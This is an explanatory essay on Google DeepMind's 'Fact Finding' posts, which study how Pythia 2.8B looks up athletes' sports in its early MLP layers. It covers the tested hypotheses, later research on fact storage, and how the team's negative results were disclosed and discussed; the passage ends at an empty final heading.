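# Google DeepMind's Fact Finding sequence and the publishing of negative interpretability results

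## What the team tried to explain, and the part it did explain

*Fact Finding* is a sequence of five posts by Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah, of the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal activations and weights. The posts appeared in December 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The authors ask readers to treat the first post as the main text and the other four as appendices. The team wanted to know how a language model retrieves an athlete's sport when given the athlete's name. They found which layers retrieve the sport and how it gets from there to the model's answer. They did not achieve their main goal, which was to find out how the neurons in those layers retrieve the sport.

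### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It starts by exchanging each token for a vector, its embedding, from a fixed table. That vector is the beginning of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions. One comes from its attention heads, components that copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. The other comes from its MLP layer, a layer of neurons that processes each token position separately. If x is the residual stream at one position, and a and m are what attention and the MLP layer add at layer l, then

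x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

and after the last layer the model converts x into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

Attention is the only route between positions, so whatever "Michael" contributes to the processing of "Jordan" has to come through an attention head. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ablate a single component, which means replacing its output with an average, zero or its value on another input to see what depends on it. A linear probe leaves the computation unchanged. It is a linear classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. If a probe at some layer can tell baseball players from basketball players, information about the sport is present there in a simple form, though that alone doesn't prove that the model uses it. With enough such experiments, researchers can sometimes isolate a circuit, the set of components and connections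 that carries out a given task.

### Why athletes and their sports

Nearly all the circuits that researchers had explained by 2023 were sparse, meaning that a few components accounted for most of the behaviour. The usual method depends on this sparsity. Researchers start at the output, find the few components that matter most, then the few that feed those, and so on back towards the input. Nanda and colleagues wanted a case where superposition would make this method hard to use. In superposition, a model is hypothesised to represent more features than it has neurons or dimensions by spreading each feature over many of them. They regarded circuits with superposition as one of the field's main open problems and a particular obstacle to work on MLP layers.

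Facts looked like a good place to find superposition. A model can finish learning a grammatical pattern, but there are always more facts to memorise, so training should reward packing them tightly. Facts of the same type also seldom interfere with each other, because the model never has to produce Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's sport at the same token. With people's names, "Adam" and "Smith" each belong to many people, so the model must combine the two tokens before it can attach the right facts. Researchers call this step detokenization. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) had already reported superposition in early MLP layers for compound words such as "social security", but it did not explain the mechanism neuron by neuron.

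All this gave the team reason to expect superposition in the athlete task, but did not show that it occurs there. The pressure to compress comes from the total number of facts the model has memorised, not from the athletes alone. The five MLP layers that turned out to matter have about 10,000 neurons each, enough to give each of the study's 1,500 athletes its own neuron. The team lists this as a weakness of its analysis, but guesses that even a model of this size has stored more than 50,000 facts in total.

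The team also had earlier evidence about where in a model factual recall happens. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran a model on factual prompts three times, once normally, once with noise added to the subject's name, and once with the noise but with a single internal state restored to its value from the normal run. If restoring a state brings back the right answer, that state must contain something needed for recall. Across 1,000 facts, such states clustered at the last token of the subject's name, where MLP layers in the middle of the model contributed most of the effect.

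A year later, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen positions at chosen layers and concluded that recall happens in three steps. First, early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the representation at its last token. Next, information about the relation (say, "is owned by") moves to the end of the prompt. Attention heads there then extract the matching attribute from the subject's representation. Neither group had examined what individual neurons in the early MLP layers were doing.

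### From a name to a sport

The team chose Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers, because it was the smallest that could name the right sport for a large number of athletes. Each prompt began with a completed example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by a sentence for the model to complete, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Without the example, the model often gave "his" or "her" a substantial probability of being the next word. Golf was a neutral choice because the athletes under study all played baseball, basketball or American football.

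The team started with several thousand athletes from the public database Wikidata and kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The researchers concede in a footnote to their second post that this filter probably introduced some bias. If the model picked a sport at random for a thousand athletes it had never memorised, it would be right about 333 times, and those athletes would enter the dataset as if the model had memorised their sports. The 50% threshold, which applies to the model's whole vocabulary, makes such lucky picks rarer. It also guarantees the full model's 100% accuracy, which is the baseline for everything that follows.

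In the simplified circuit, "Michael Jordan" goes through three stages:

1. In layers 0 and 1, attention heads copy "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the two tokens now sit side by side in one vector.
2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn that vector into a representation of the person, from which a linear map can read off "basketball".
3. Attention heads in the middle and later layers, working at the final "of", draw on the "Jordan" position and raise the score of "basketball". The most important is L16H20, which is head 20 in layer 16.

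The team found these stages by working backwards from the answer. It took a prompt about the basketball player Tim Duncan and replaced one component's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from another prompt, such as one about the baseball player George Brett. It then measured how far basketball's score fell relative to baseball's. Only a few components made much difference. Some of these were attention heads that drew mostly on the last token of the name, so the sport had to be present at that token already. The next five most important heads got much of their effect by reading what L16H20 had written at that token.

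That let the team replace most of the model's upper half with a probe derived from the model's own weights, by multiplying L16H20's copying weights with the output weights for "baseball", "basketball" and "football". Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. Part of the loss occurs because the probe always reads the last token of the name, while L16H20 sometimes reads an earlier one. This may be because four tokens of a five-token name are enough to identify the athlete. For much of the project the team had used an ordinary trained probe instead. The weights-derived version is harder to overfit, needs no training data, and is clearly linked to what the model itself computes.

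The probe only has to choose among three sports, while the full model must also produce a sport rather than some other kind of answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied that wider question in the same model. Some heads extract an athlete's sport even when the prompt asks for the athlete's country. Others respond to the wording of the question and raise the scores of many sports at once. The right answer gets the highest score because these separate contributions add up on it. The readout therefore involves several heads, though a single head's weights are enough to recover the sport.

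The team used the probe to find how early the sport appears in the residual stream. At the last token of the name, the probe was right about 90% of the time by layer 6, and its accuracy had largely levelled off by layer 8. The team then ran two ablations. Deleting everything before the name, which left only "George Brett" after a start-of-text marker, had little effect, so the model evidently retrieves the sport whenever the name appears, even if the text hasn't mentioned sport. Removing attention from layer 2 onwards also had little effect, but removing it in layer 0 or layer 1 severely reduced accuracy. So the model combines the tokens of the name in the first two layers, and MLP layers then process the result at a single position.

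With all these simplifications applied, accuracy was 94% if the stack of MLP layers ran up to layer 15, and 85% if it stopped at layer 6. The team chose layer 6 but acknowledged that it could have stopped almost anywhere between 4 and 15, because accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with smaller gains after about layer 5. It thought the later MLP layers only strengthen a signal that is already there. This doesn't quite fit the figures, because the same post argues that when the later attention heads strengthen a signal, they make the model more confident but not more accurate. Some of the nine-point gain from the later MLP layers may well come from further lookup.

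The last simplification concerns the input. Removing MLP layer 1 lowered the two figures to 81% and 90%. In Pythia the attention heads and the MLP layer of a given layer run in parallel, so MLP layer 0 receives nothing but the token's own embedding and amounts to a second embedding table. For athletes whose names have exactly two tokens, the team could then also fix the attention weights at their average values, and the whole of layers 0 and 1 reduced to an addition:

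input to layer 2 = F("Michael") + S("Jordan") + constant

Here F and S are lookup tables for first names and surnames. They place their entries in different parts of the vector space, so "Duncan" as a first name is represented differently from "Duncan" as a surname. Five MLP layers process this sum, followed by a three-way linear readout. The Google DeepMind researchers report in their third post that the result is correct for 86% of the athletes in a filtered dataset. This figure covers only two-token names and isn't directly comparable with the 81% and 85% above. The researchers stress that they extracted this small network from a trained language model rather than training it for the purpose.

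In its second post, the Google DeepMind team presents the circuit as a refinement of earlier findings, especially those of Geva and colleagues, and does not claim a substantial advance. That seems fair, since the broad stages were already known and the team added a version small enough to analyze part by part.

### The multi-token embedding

Nanda and colleagues drew a more general hypothesis from this circuit. A model's embedding table has a vector for each single token, but many entities have names that span several tokens. The team proposed that early layers, roughly the first 10 to 20%, build a representation of the whole entity at the last token of its name. They called this representation the multi-token embedding. The one for Michael Jordan would have a component along a "plays basketball" direction, another for his team, and others for whatever else the model has memorised about him.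 Later layers could then extract the relevant facts regardless of how the early layers had produced them.

The evidence for this comes mainly from one attribute of athletes, and the team calls it speculative to extend the finding to other facts. They expect it to hold when a model recognises an entity and recalls something about it, but think it may fail when an answer takes several steps of reasoning.

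Later research supports parts of this account and complicates others. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes the same division of labour for ordinary words, in which attention brings in the earlier fragments and an MLP layer combines them with the current one. But its method works only on words that have a single token of their own, which the experimenters split artificially, so it leaves open whether names are processed the same way. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one cannot, in general, decode all of a name's tokens from the last token's vector. This counts against a strong reading on which the last token holds everything, but it is compatible with the team's narrower finding, because a vector can carry "plays basketball" without preserving the spelling of the player's name.

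In the fifth post, the team itself tested a stronger claim, that early layers in general only process nearby tokens. It cut ordinary passages of text down to the last few tokens and compared the residual stream with the one from the full passage. The two were most similar in the early layers and became gradually less so up to about layer 10. But even after layer 0, the similarity was often below 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical direction, so processing in the early layers tends to be local but is not entirely so.

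The team could not explain how the middle of the circuit, its five MLP layers, works. The input to these layers is a sum of two vectors that the team could write down, and the output is a choice among three sports. No linear map can reliably get from one to the other. If adding "Michael" to "Jordan" gives basketball, and adding "Tim" to "Duncan" does too, then a linear map must also favour basketball for at least one of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", whatever sport they play. The neurons therefore have to respond to the combination of names, and about 50,000 of them, all with known weights, do this well enough to place most of the athletes correctly. More recently, in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found single early-layer neurons whose suppression made Qwen2.5-7B lose its facts about one person or place. They found weaker effects in six other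 models, but Pythia was not among them.

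## Why the lookup itself stayed unexplained

The five MLP layers cannot do their work linearly, and a single equation shows why. Let f be any linear score for "plays basketball" that one could compute from the sum of the two name vectors. Then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

because both sides add up the same four names. If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan score 3 each, the two swapped names total 6, so at least one of them scores 3 or more and passes as a basketball player too.

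Neurons can avoid this because they apply a non-linear function to their input. The simplest one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. If is_Michael and is_Jordan equal 1 when that name is present and 0 otherwise, then ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1) is a logical AND, equal to 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith, Keith Jordan and everyone else. Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smoothed ReLU that can compute nearly the same thing.

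To measure how much a neuron behaves like an AND, the Google DeepMind researchers used a quantity they call the non-linear excess. Let A mean "the first name is Michael", let B mean "the surname is Jordan", and let E be the neuron's average activation over all names that fit a description. The non-linear excess is

E(A and B) − E(B without A) − E(A without B) + E(neither)

For an AND this comes to 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For an OR, which is active if either name is present, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A neuron that only adds its two inputs gets 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The model has to produce a positive excess somewhere in the five layers, and the team formed two hypotheses about how.

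### Neurons that recognise whole names

Under the first hypothesis, single-step detokenization, individual neurons perform ANDs directly on the name tokens and output all the facts the model has stored about the person. To involve superposition, the team supposed that each neuron responds to many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons, rather than each athlete having one dedicated neuron. A neuron that serves both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would in effect test for (Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan). It would respond wrongly to Tim Jordan, and it would add Duncan's facts to Michael Jordan's. But Michael Jordan would share his other neurons with different athletes, so the errors would vary from neuron to neuron while the correct facts added up.

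This scheme needs only one layer, so cutting the connections between the five layers should do little harm. The team replaced what each MLP layer passes to each later one with an average, without changing its direct contribution to later attention heads. Performance fell significantly, especially when the connection started at layer 2. The researchers consider this fairly weak evidence against the scheme. For example, layer 2 might only double the surname's vector, and later layers might have adapted to the doubled version. Cutting the connection would then hurt performance even though layer 2 had computed nothing about the athlete.

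The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The Google DeepMind team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia outputs correctly, including his sport, league, team, shirt number and film *Space Jam*. The team replaced each neuron in the five layers with its average, one at a time, and recorded the change in the log probability of each correct answer. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another. Only the effects on his NBA draft year and Olympic year were moderately correlated, perhaps because both answers are years. Even the effects on his sport and league, which are very closely related facts, were less correlated. The test covered only one athlete, and other neurons may compensate when one is missing, but the result is hard to reconcile with neurons that output all of Jordan's facts together.

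The most elaborate test used the non-linear excess. If the hypothesis holds, the neurons that feed L16H20, the attention head behind the team's probe, should perform the AND themselves. The team measured how much each neuron's GELU increased the excess, ignoring decreases, then weighted each increase by the neuron's direct effect on the head and added them up. For the median athlete, the sum was about 23% of the total excess that reached the probe. Earlier neurons must therefore do much of the combining of the two names, and later ones pass on or strengthen the results.

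The researchers are wary of this experiment because it takes a difference of differences of differences and involved many subjective choices, though they report that the result held when they varied those choices. The 23% figure is well below what the hypothesis requires but well above zero, so some neurons probably do combine the names and write the sport in one step. The team rejects the strong version of the hypothesis but allows that a weaker one may be partly true.

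### Scrambling names before reading them

The second hypothesis, hash and lookup, is that the early MLP layers act like a hash function. A hash function turns an input into an output that looks random, so similar inputs get unrelated outputs. The early layers would turn each name into a code almost at right angles to every other name's code, even if the two names share a surname. Later layers would then match these codes to facts.

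Suppose a neuron's input weights are the sum of the codes of all baseball players. Its input for any name is then the sum of the overlaps between that name's code and the players' codes. If the codes are nearly at right angles to one another, every overlap is close to zero except a code's overlap with itself, so the neuron responds to baseball players and hardly anyone else. Without the scrambling, it would also respond to people who share only a first or last name with a player. The hypothesis also fits the Michael Jordan experiment, because one neuron could pick out basketball players and a different one people who play for Chicago teams.

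Google DeepMind found evidence against the strict version of the hashing hypothesis, in which the early layers contain no information about athletes. The team trained linear probes to predict the sport on 80% of the names and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was about 50% on the summed tokens, against 33% for guessing, because some tokens are distinctive enough to indicate the sport. It then rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a marked step between layers 4 and 5, whereas pure hashing would have kept it flat and then made it jump. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, as early as layer 1. The team had not expected the strict version to hold, because even if the early layers started out as a pure hash, further training would push them to favour the names that matter.

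Some evidence also supported the hypothesis. The team averaged an MLP layer's outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, then for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, and measured the distance between the two averages. In a linear layer this distance would be zero. The team divided it by the distance for arbitrary unknown names, so 100% would mean the swapped names were no closer to the originals than unrelated names were. Most layers scored 60–70%. In the residual stream, which still contains the original sum, the figure rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

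Any non-linear layer will break up the sum to some extent, but layers with randomly shuffled weights reached only 20–40%. Training evidently made the layers better at it. This counts slightly against the original hypothesis, in which hashing was the easy part and a random layer would do it well.

This leaves a weak version, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also carry some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. The researchers think their evidence broadly supports this version but admit that they could not find a way to falsify it. It sets no limit on how much information about the sport the early layers may carry, so almost any probe result is compatible with it. It also doesn't specify which neurons scramble the names or how later ones match a code to a sport, which the team had set out to learn.

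Neuron 6045 in layer 5 was easier to understand than the rest. It tends to be more active for baseball players than for other athletes, with an ROC AUC of 89.3%. This means that, given a random baseball player and a random other athlete, the neuron is more active for the baseball player 89.3% of the time. It also affects the model's answer. When the team fixed the neuron at its average value, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, roughly equivalent to the typical probability of the right answer falling from 85% to 75%.

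This neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that is already present, since its input weights partly line up with the direction it writes to. But when the team removed that direction and two related ones from its input, the AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so the neuron must get much of its information elsewhere. It also responds to text unrelated to baseball. On Wikipedia text, it was active on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping". The neuron is one place where the model groups baseball players together, but finding it doesn't explain how the earlier layers make George Brett recognisable as one of them.

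### The argument that there may be nothing to read

After these results the team asked whether a readable mechanism was to be expected at all. In its fourth post, Google DeepMind argues that for pure memorisation it is not. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A circuit explanation breaks an algorithm into simple steps whose inputs and outputs are features that mean something for the task.
2. In pure memorisation, no general feature of the input helps to find the answer. If one did, it would also help with new cases, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation.
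3. The intermediate states can therefore hold only general features that are irrelevant to the answer, or arbitrary mixtures of features that identify individual examples.
4. Neither kind supplies the steps that a circuit explanation needs. All that remains is to write out the table of names and answers.

The team calls general features macrofeatures and highly specific ones microfeatures. "First name is George" is a macrofeature because many athletes share it, but it doesn't determine which sport they play. "Is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature. "Plays basketball" is a macrofeature that would identify the sport, but the model cannot use it to find the answer because it is the answer.

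One can always describe a neuron in terms of microfeatures. If a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, it represents 3 × "is LeBron James" + 1 × "is Aaron Judge", and so on for the other names. Each neuron is then a lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of these tables. Training has found numbers that make the sum correct for those athletes. The same description works for a neuron in an image classifier, provided the set of images is finite. But that neuron may also have a shorter description, such as "detects a vertical edge on the left", because edges help to classify new images. The team contends that in pure memorisation, the table is the only description.

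The second premise holds by definition, but the sports task is not quite a case of pure memorisation. Some names give the sport away, as the 50% probe accuracy on the summed tokens shows, and the model may also pick up on a name's cultural origin. The team calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compares them to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. The argument covers only the exceptions. For athletes these are a large share, since the team doubts that rules of thumb could get anywhere near the model's accuracy. In a comment under Nanda and colleagues' first post, Lawrence Chan offers canary strings as a purer example. These are unique sequences that developers put into datasets to detect whether a model has trained on them, and some models can recite them.

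The step to the conclusion is more doubtful, because a mechanism can be organised in an understandable way even if none of its intermediate values means anything. Pure hash and lookup would have been an example. The code for Michael Jordan would mean nothing in itself, but "scramble, then match" would still be an explanation. Google DeepMind grants this and suggests another possibility, that each neuron is a weak classifier, only a little better than chance, and the network adds up their outputs. Its reply is mostly practical. Whenever the team refuted one such hypothesis, several similar ones remained, many of them harder to test, and it knew of no efficient way to search through them. It also wonders how useful such an explanation would be without meaningful intermediate values.

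The failure is also limited as evidence, because the 1,500 athletes place few constraints on about 50,000 neurons, so many accounts of the weights would fit the same answers. Some of the difficulty of choosing between them may come from the small dataset rather than the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues concede that a readable design, such as one neuron per person, is conceivable, but they consider it inefficient and see no reason why training should produce it. This is only an expectation, and they write that they are nowhere near being able to rule out a readable account.

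### Later research on how networks store facts

The table picture suggests that a network stores each fact separately. *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) tested this idea in image networks, using random labels or random pixels so that there was nothing to generalise from. As the training set grew, a network could memorise all of it after seeing each example fewer times. Adding examples should not make any single one easier to learn if the entries are independent, so the entries evidently affect one another during training, even when they share no structure. Networks with different random starting points also memorised the same labels but disagreed on new images, which fits the team's view that many different sets of weights can satisfy the same table. But these experiments concern how image networks learn and behave, and don't show how a trained language model looks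 up a name.

A group largely based at Stanford built MLP layers that store facts by a known mechanism, rather than reverse-engineering existing ones. In the first design, one part of the layer compresses each input into a short code and the other part expands the code into the answer. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues describe this design for a general audience in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) tests whether a transformer really uses such a layer by swapping in one that stores different facts and checking whether the answers change accordingly. To make this work, the experimenters had to remove the residual connections and freeze parts of the attention layer, so the setting is quite unlike Pythia.

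The newer design, by Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, is closer to hash and lookup. The weights into the hidden neurons are random and contain no facts. The output weights are a sum with one term per fact. For an input z, the layer produces approximately

output(z) = Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · z)²

where kᵢ is the vector for the i-th stored name and vᵢ is the vector for its answer. Each stored answer therefore counts in proportion to the squared overlap between its name and the input. The squaring is enough to solve the problem of the swapped names. Treat Michael, Jordan, Tim and Duncan as vectors at right angles, scale each full name to length 1, and store Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as basketball players. The basketball scores are then:

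| Name | Adding the overlaps | Adding the squared overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Michael Duncan | ½ + ½ = 1 | ¼ + ¼ = ½ |
| Tim Jordan | ½ + ½ = 1 | ¼ + ¼ = ½ |

The design shows that a layer can look up facts by a fully understood method, and that its parameter count can grow with the number of facts at the slowest possible rate. It doesn't show that trained models work this way. Garcia and colleagues analyze only constructed layers in a one-layer transformer and leave pretrained models to future work. Even their most efficient version needs about six to ten times as many parameters as a trained layer that stores the same facts, so training finds a more compact solution than any they can construct.

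They do prove that, under certain conditions, any MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as a memory of the examples it has processed. But this rewriting is an algebraic identity that holds whether the layer memorises or generalises. Much like the Google DeepMind team's table, it is available either way, so it doesn't explain how a particular layer works. It also requires at least as many examples as the layer has neurons. The athlete dataset would not qualify, because it has 1,500 athletes and each layer has about 10,000 neurons.

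Other work bears on the team's premise that MLP computation is too spread out for the usual methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits among the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's subject-verb agreement almost perfectly. They also traced how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

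A trained model's MLP circuits can be much sparser than researchers had assumed. But grammar has useful general features, such as whether the subject is plural, and the memorisation argument gives reason to expect readable steps in tasks like that. The Dallas example does involve stored facts, but it shows which neurons carry "Texas" on a given prompt, and a one-word city name doesn't require the model to combine a first name with a surname. Arora and colleagues did not test how early layers look up thousands of names.

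The most direct evidence about lookup in a trained model comes from Yona and colleagues, who found single-entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B by looking for neurons that responded steadily to one name across different prompts. Suppressing an entity's neuron selectively impaired recall for 131 of 200 well-known entities. They also replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, gave the placeholder the average vector of many entities and switched on that entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron. The neuron for Barack Obama, in layer 2, also responded to most misspellings of his name.

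Such a neuron comes close to the readable design that Nanda and colleagues thought training had no reason to produce. It represents a single microfeature, "is Barack Obama", and gives the model access to more than one fact about him. This partly revives the idea behind single-step detokenization, although in the original hypothesis each neuron served many people. However, the experimenters suppressed a neuron by reversing its sign, which can do more damage than switching it off. They also chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the result look stronger than it is.

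The finding is hard to extend to Pythia. If Michael Jordan had a neuron like Obama's anywhere in layers 2 to 6, it should have affected many of his nine facts and stood out when the Google DeepMind team plotted those facts against each other. But the team saw no relation between them. Models may differ in this respect, since the effects were weaker in the other six models Yona and colleagues tested. Even in Qwen, their experiments show what happens when the Obama neuron is on or off, but not how the earlier layers turn the tokens of his name into a signal that activates it.

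## How the failure was reported, and what readers did with it

*Fact Finding* contains several kinds of negative result, and a reader can conclude something different from each. The team tested and refuted the strong form of single-step detokenization, in which neurons recognise whole names and output every stored fact, so nobody needs to repeat those tests on the same model.

The weak version of hash and lookup remains undecided, and anyone who wants to pursue it should first state it sharply enough to test.

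The team also never reached the neuron-level explanation it wanted. How much this counts against there being one depends on how likely the team was to miss it. In terms of odds,

odds of no readable mechanism after the failure = odds before × P(failure if there is none) / P(failure if there is one)

If no readable mechanism exists, a search for one will almost certainly fail. If a team like this one would overlook an existing mechanism half the time, its failure doubles the odds that none exists. If it would overlook one nine times out of ten, the failure raises the odds by only about 11%. Readers cannot estimate even roughly how likely the team was to overlook a mechanism unless they know what it tried and for how long.

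### What the team disclosed

Nanda and colleagues write in the summary at the top of their first post that they have "fallen short of the main goal". In the same sentence, they claim some conceptual progress on why the problem was hard. They worked out much of that explanation after the attempt failed, to make sense of the failure, so it is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding.

In the third post, the Google DeepMind team presented most of its tests as a prediction, an experiment, a result and a "nuance". One test cut the connections between the MLP layers, which harmed the model's performance. The nuance is that later layers might have adapted to a fixed change, so the harm is only weak evidence against single-step detokenization, although an absence of harm would have been strong evidence for it. The team also reports that the harm was much clearer in the model's loss than in its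 accuracy. When many components contribute to an answer, removing one can make the model less confident without changing its top choice, so accuracy alone would have understated the effect.

This layout lets a reader accept a measurement while rejecting its interpretation. It isn't preregistration, though, since the team doesn't say which predictions it wrote down before seeing the data, and it turned to the hash and lookup hypothesis partly because single-step detokenization had already failed.

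The researchers also kept in their write-up an experiment that turned out not to test what they thought it did. They wanted to know whether the baseball neuron in layer 5 helps look up individual players or only amplifies a "plays baseball" signal that earlier layers have already written. They removed from each athlete's residual stream vector everything in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors. With about 1,500 athletes and 2,560 dimensions, this removed around 60% of the dimensions. The remainder was supposed to be unique to that athlete. The neuron still separated baseball players from the rest when applied to these remainders, with an ROC AUC of about 60% (chance is 50%), which looked like evidence of lookup.

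The procedure is flawed because it doesn't necessarily remove what the athletes have in common. Suppose the first of three coordinates stands for "plays baseball" and the other two for individual quirks. One baseball player is (1, 1, 0), a second is (1, 0, 1), and a basketball player is (0, 0, 1). Removing the first player's direction from the second player's vector means subtracting half of (1, 1, 0), which leaves (½, −½, 1). The basketball player's vector doesn't change because it is at right angles to the first player's. The baseball coordinate is now ½ for the second baseball player and 0 for the basketball player, so it still reveals which sport each one plays.

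The team describes the same problem using a shared baseball direction with a lot of random noise on top. Even 1,500 noisy vectors may not capture the shared direction exactly, so the subtraction can leave some of it behind. The 60% could come from individual information or from this leftover shared information. One author had been excited about the result, but according to a footnote, a co-author thinks the leftover explanation was obvious all along. The team included the experiment "for pedagogical purposes", which seems justified because another group could easily have run the same test and believed the result.

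Nanda and colleagues also reported that they had essentially given up after the equivalent of one person working full time for six to seven months. They did most of this work before the surge of research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, in the hope that each is understandable. The team would probably try SAEs if it started again, but it doubts that they would solve the problem. SAEs help describe what activations represent, whereas the team wanted to know how the weights compute them. Readers can tell from this that specialists made a serious but limited effort with the tools of 2023, so the failure is stronger evidence about those tools than about whether an explanation exists.

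Nanda and colleagues mainly advise treating the early layers as a black box and studying how the model represents facts and how later layers use them. They also ask for attempts to refute their account of multi-token embeddings, and for practical tasks that require understanding computation in superposition. In the fourth post, they suggest asking why a model gives an answer instead of how, for example with influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. They say they are unsure whether anyone else should keep trying to reverse-engineer the lookup, though they would be excited to see progress.

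### The missing toy models

In their first post, the researchers cite a second failure that would have been cleaner evidence than the first. They trained networks of one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random labels, and found them no easier to interpret than Pythia, even though they knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked. They refer readers to the fourth post for this work, but that post is a conceptual argument. It briefly mentions toy networks that learn a general pattern, but reports no experiments on toy networks that memorise.

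Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, asked in a comment under Nanda and colleagues' first post whether part of the fourth post was missing. On 5 January 2024 he added what the authors had told him privately. They had run several toy experiments and got the results they described, but left the experiments out "because the results were uniformly negative".

Readers get the conclusion of the toy experiments but not the number of pairs, the networks' accuracy or the methods the team used to search for structure, so they can't repeat the work or estimate how likely the team was to miss a readable mechanism. This is a loss because the toy networks avoided two weaknesses of the athlete study, its small dataset and the names that reveal the sport. They were therefore the natural way to check whether the difficulty came from the dataset or from memorisation itself.

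Chan also commented that his best guess for how to study the problem further was to look at more toy models of memorisation. The team had already done this, but anyone who took up the suggestion would have had to start without knowing which networks and methods had failed.

A smaller gap concerns the non-linear excess, which measures how far a neuron acts as a logical AND. The Google DeepMind researchers say they have anecdotal evidence that the result is robust, but they give no figures for the alternatives they tried. Those figures would have been worth including because the experiment was so complex.

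### How readers responded

Most of the discussion took place under the first post. On the Alignment Forum, the posts by Nanda and colleagues have scores of 49, 16, 7, 13 and 6, in order. The first has nine comments, while the third, which contains the tests of both hypotheses, has none. The detailed evidence therefore received little public scrutiny, which is unsurprising because the team presented the third post as an appendix.

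The posts also appear on LessWrong, a related forum, where a reader commented on one detail of the third post. The Google DeepMind team had listed "goal" in "football goalkeeping" among the seemingly unrelated text that activated the baseball neuron. The reader suggested that the neuron might be responding against American football, since the phrase clearly refers to soccer. This is only a guess, but it fits the team's finding that the neuron lowers the score of "football" as well as raising that of "baseball".

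Chan gave the fullest response. He called the work great despite the failure, and agreed that memorisation is a major reason to be pessimistic about ambitious reverse-engineering, the aim of explaining all or nearly all of a network's computation. He hoped that no "interesting" cognition depends largely on memorisation that researchers can't interpret. They might then recognise the circuits behind a dangerous capability without knowing how the model looks up the facts those circuits use, or even what all those facts are.

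Nanda and colleagues make much the same bet, since they expect most of the computation that matters for safety to happen in the middle and later layers. The bet looks reasonable for facts that researchers already know to look for, but less so for others. The team acknowledges in a footnote that without understanding the lookup, it may be hard to verify that one has found everything the early layers add. They suggest measuring how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts can explain. But a fact that is rarely relevant would barely affect that measure, even if it were dangerous.

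Chan also questioned one of the team's reasons for expecting superposition, the intuition that the number of facts a model stores grows faster than its number of neurons. He found this plausible but not obvious.

Other readers proposed mechanisms and experiments. One asked whether the five MLP layers might all do the same computation in parallel, gradually making the model more confident. Nanda replied that the layers must depend on one another, because cutting the connections between them breaks things. The reader could therefore use a published negative result to rule out the idea without running an experiment.

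Roger Dearnaley suggested retraining the five layers to change a single athlete's sport, while penalizing changes to the weights, and then checking which weights had changed. Repeating this for many athletes might show how widely the model spreads each fact. Nanda objected that such training may leave the old fact in place and add a new one elsewhere that cancels it. He said the fact-editing method of Meng and colleagues had turned out to have this problem. The changed weights would then show where a fact is easy to override, which may not be where the model stores it.

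The project reached a much larger audience through 3Blue1Brown, a popular YouTube channel about mathematics, and Nanda and colleagues added a greeting to their first post for visitors from the channel. The channel's video on how language models might store facts mentions the project and says that the mechanism is still not fully understood. Its running example is an idealised neuron that activates only when "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present, and then adds "basketball". The video explains that superposition probably makes real models less tidy, but the example is close to the single-step mechanism that the team had tested and rejected. Viewers may well remember the example better than the caveat.

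### Nanda's assessment a year later

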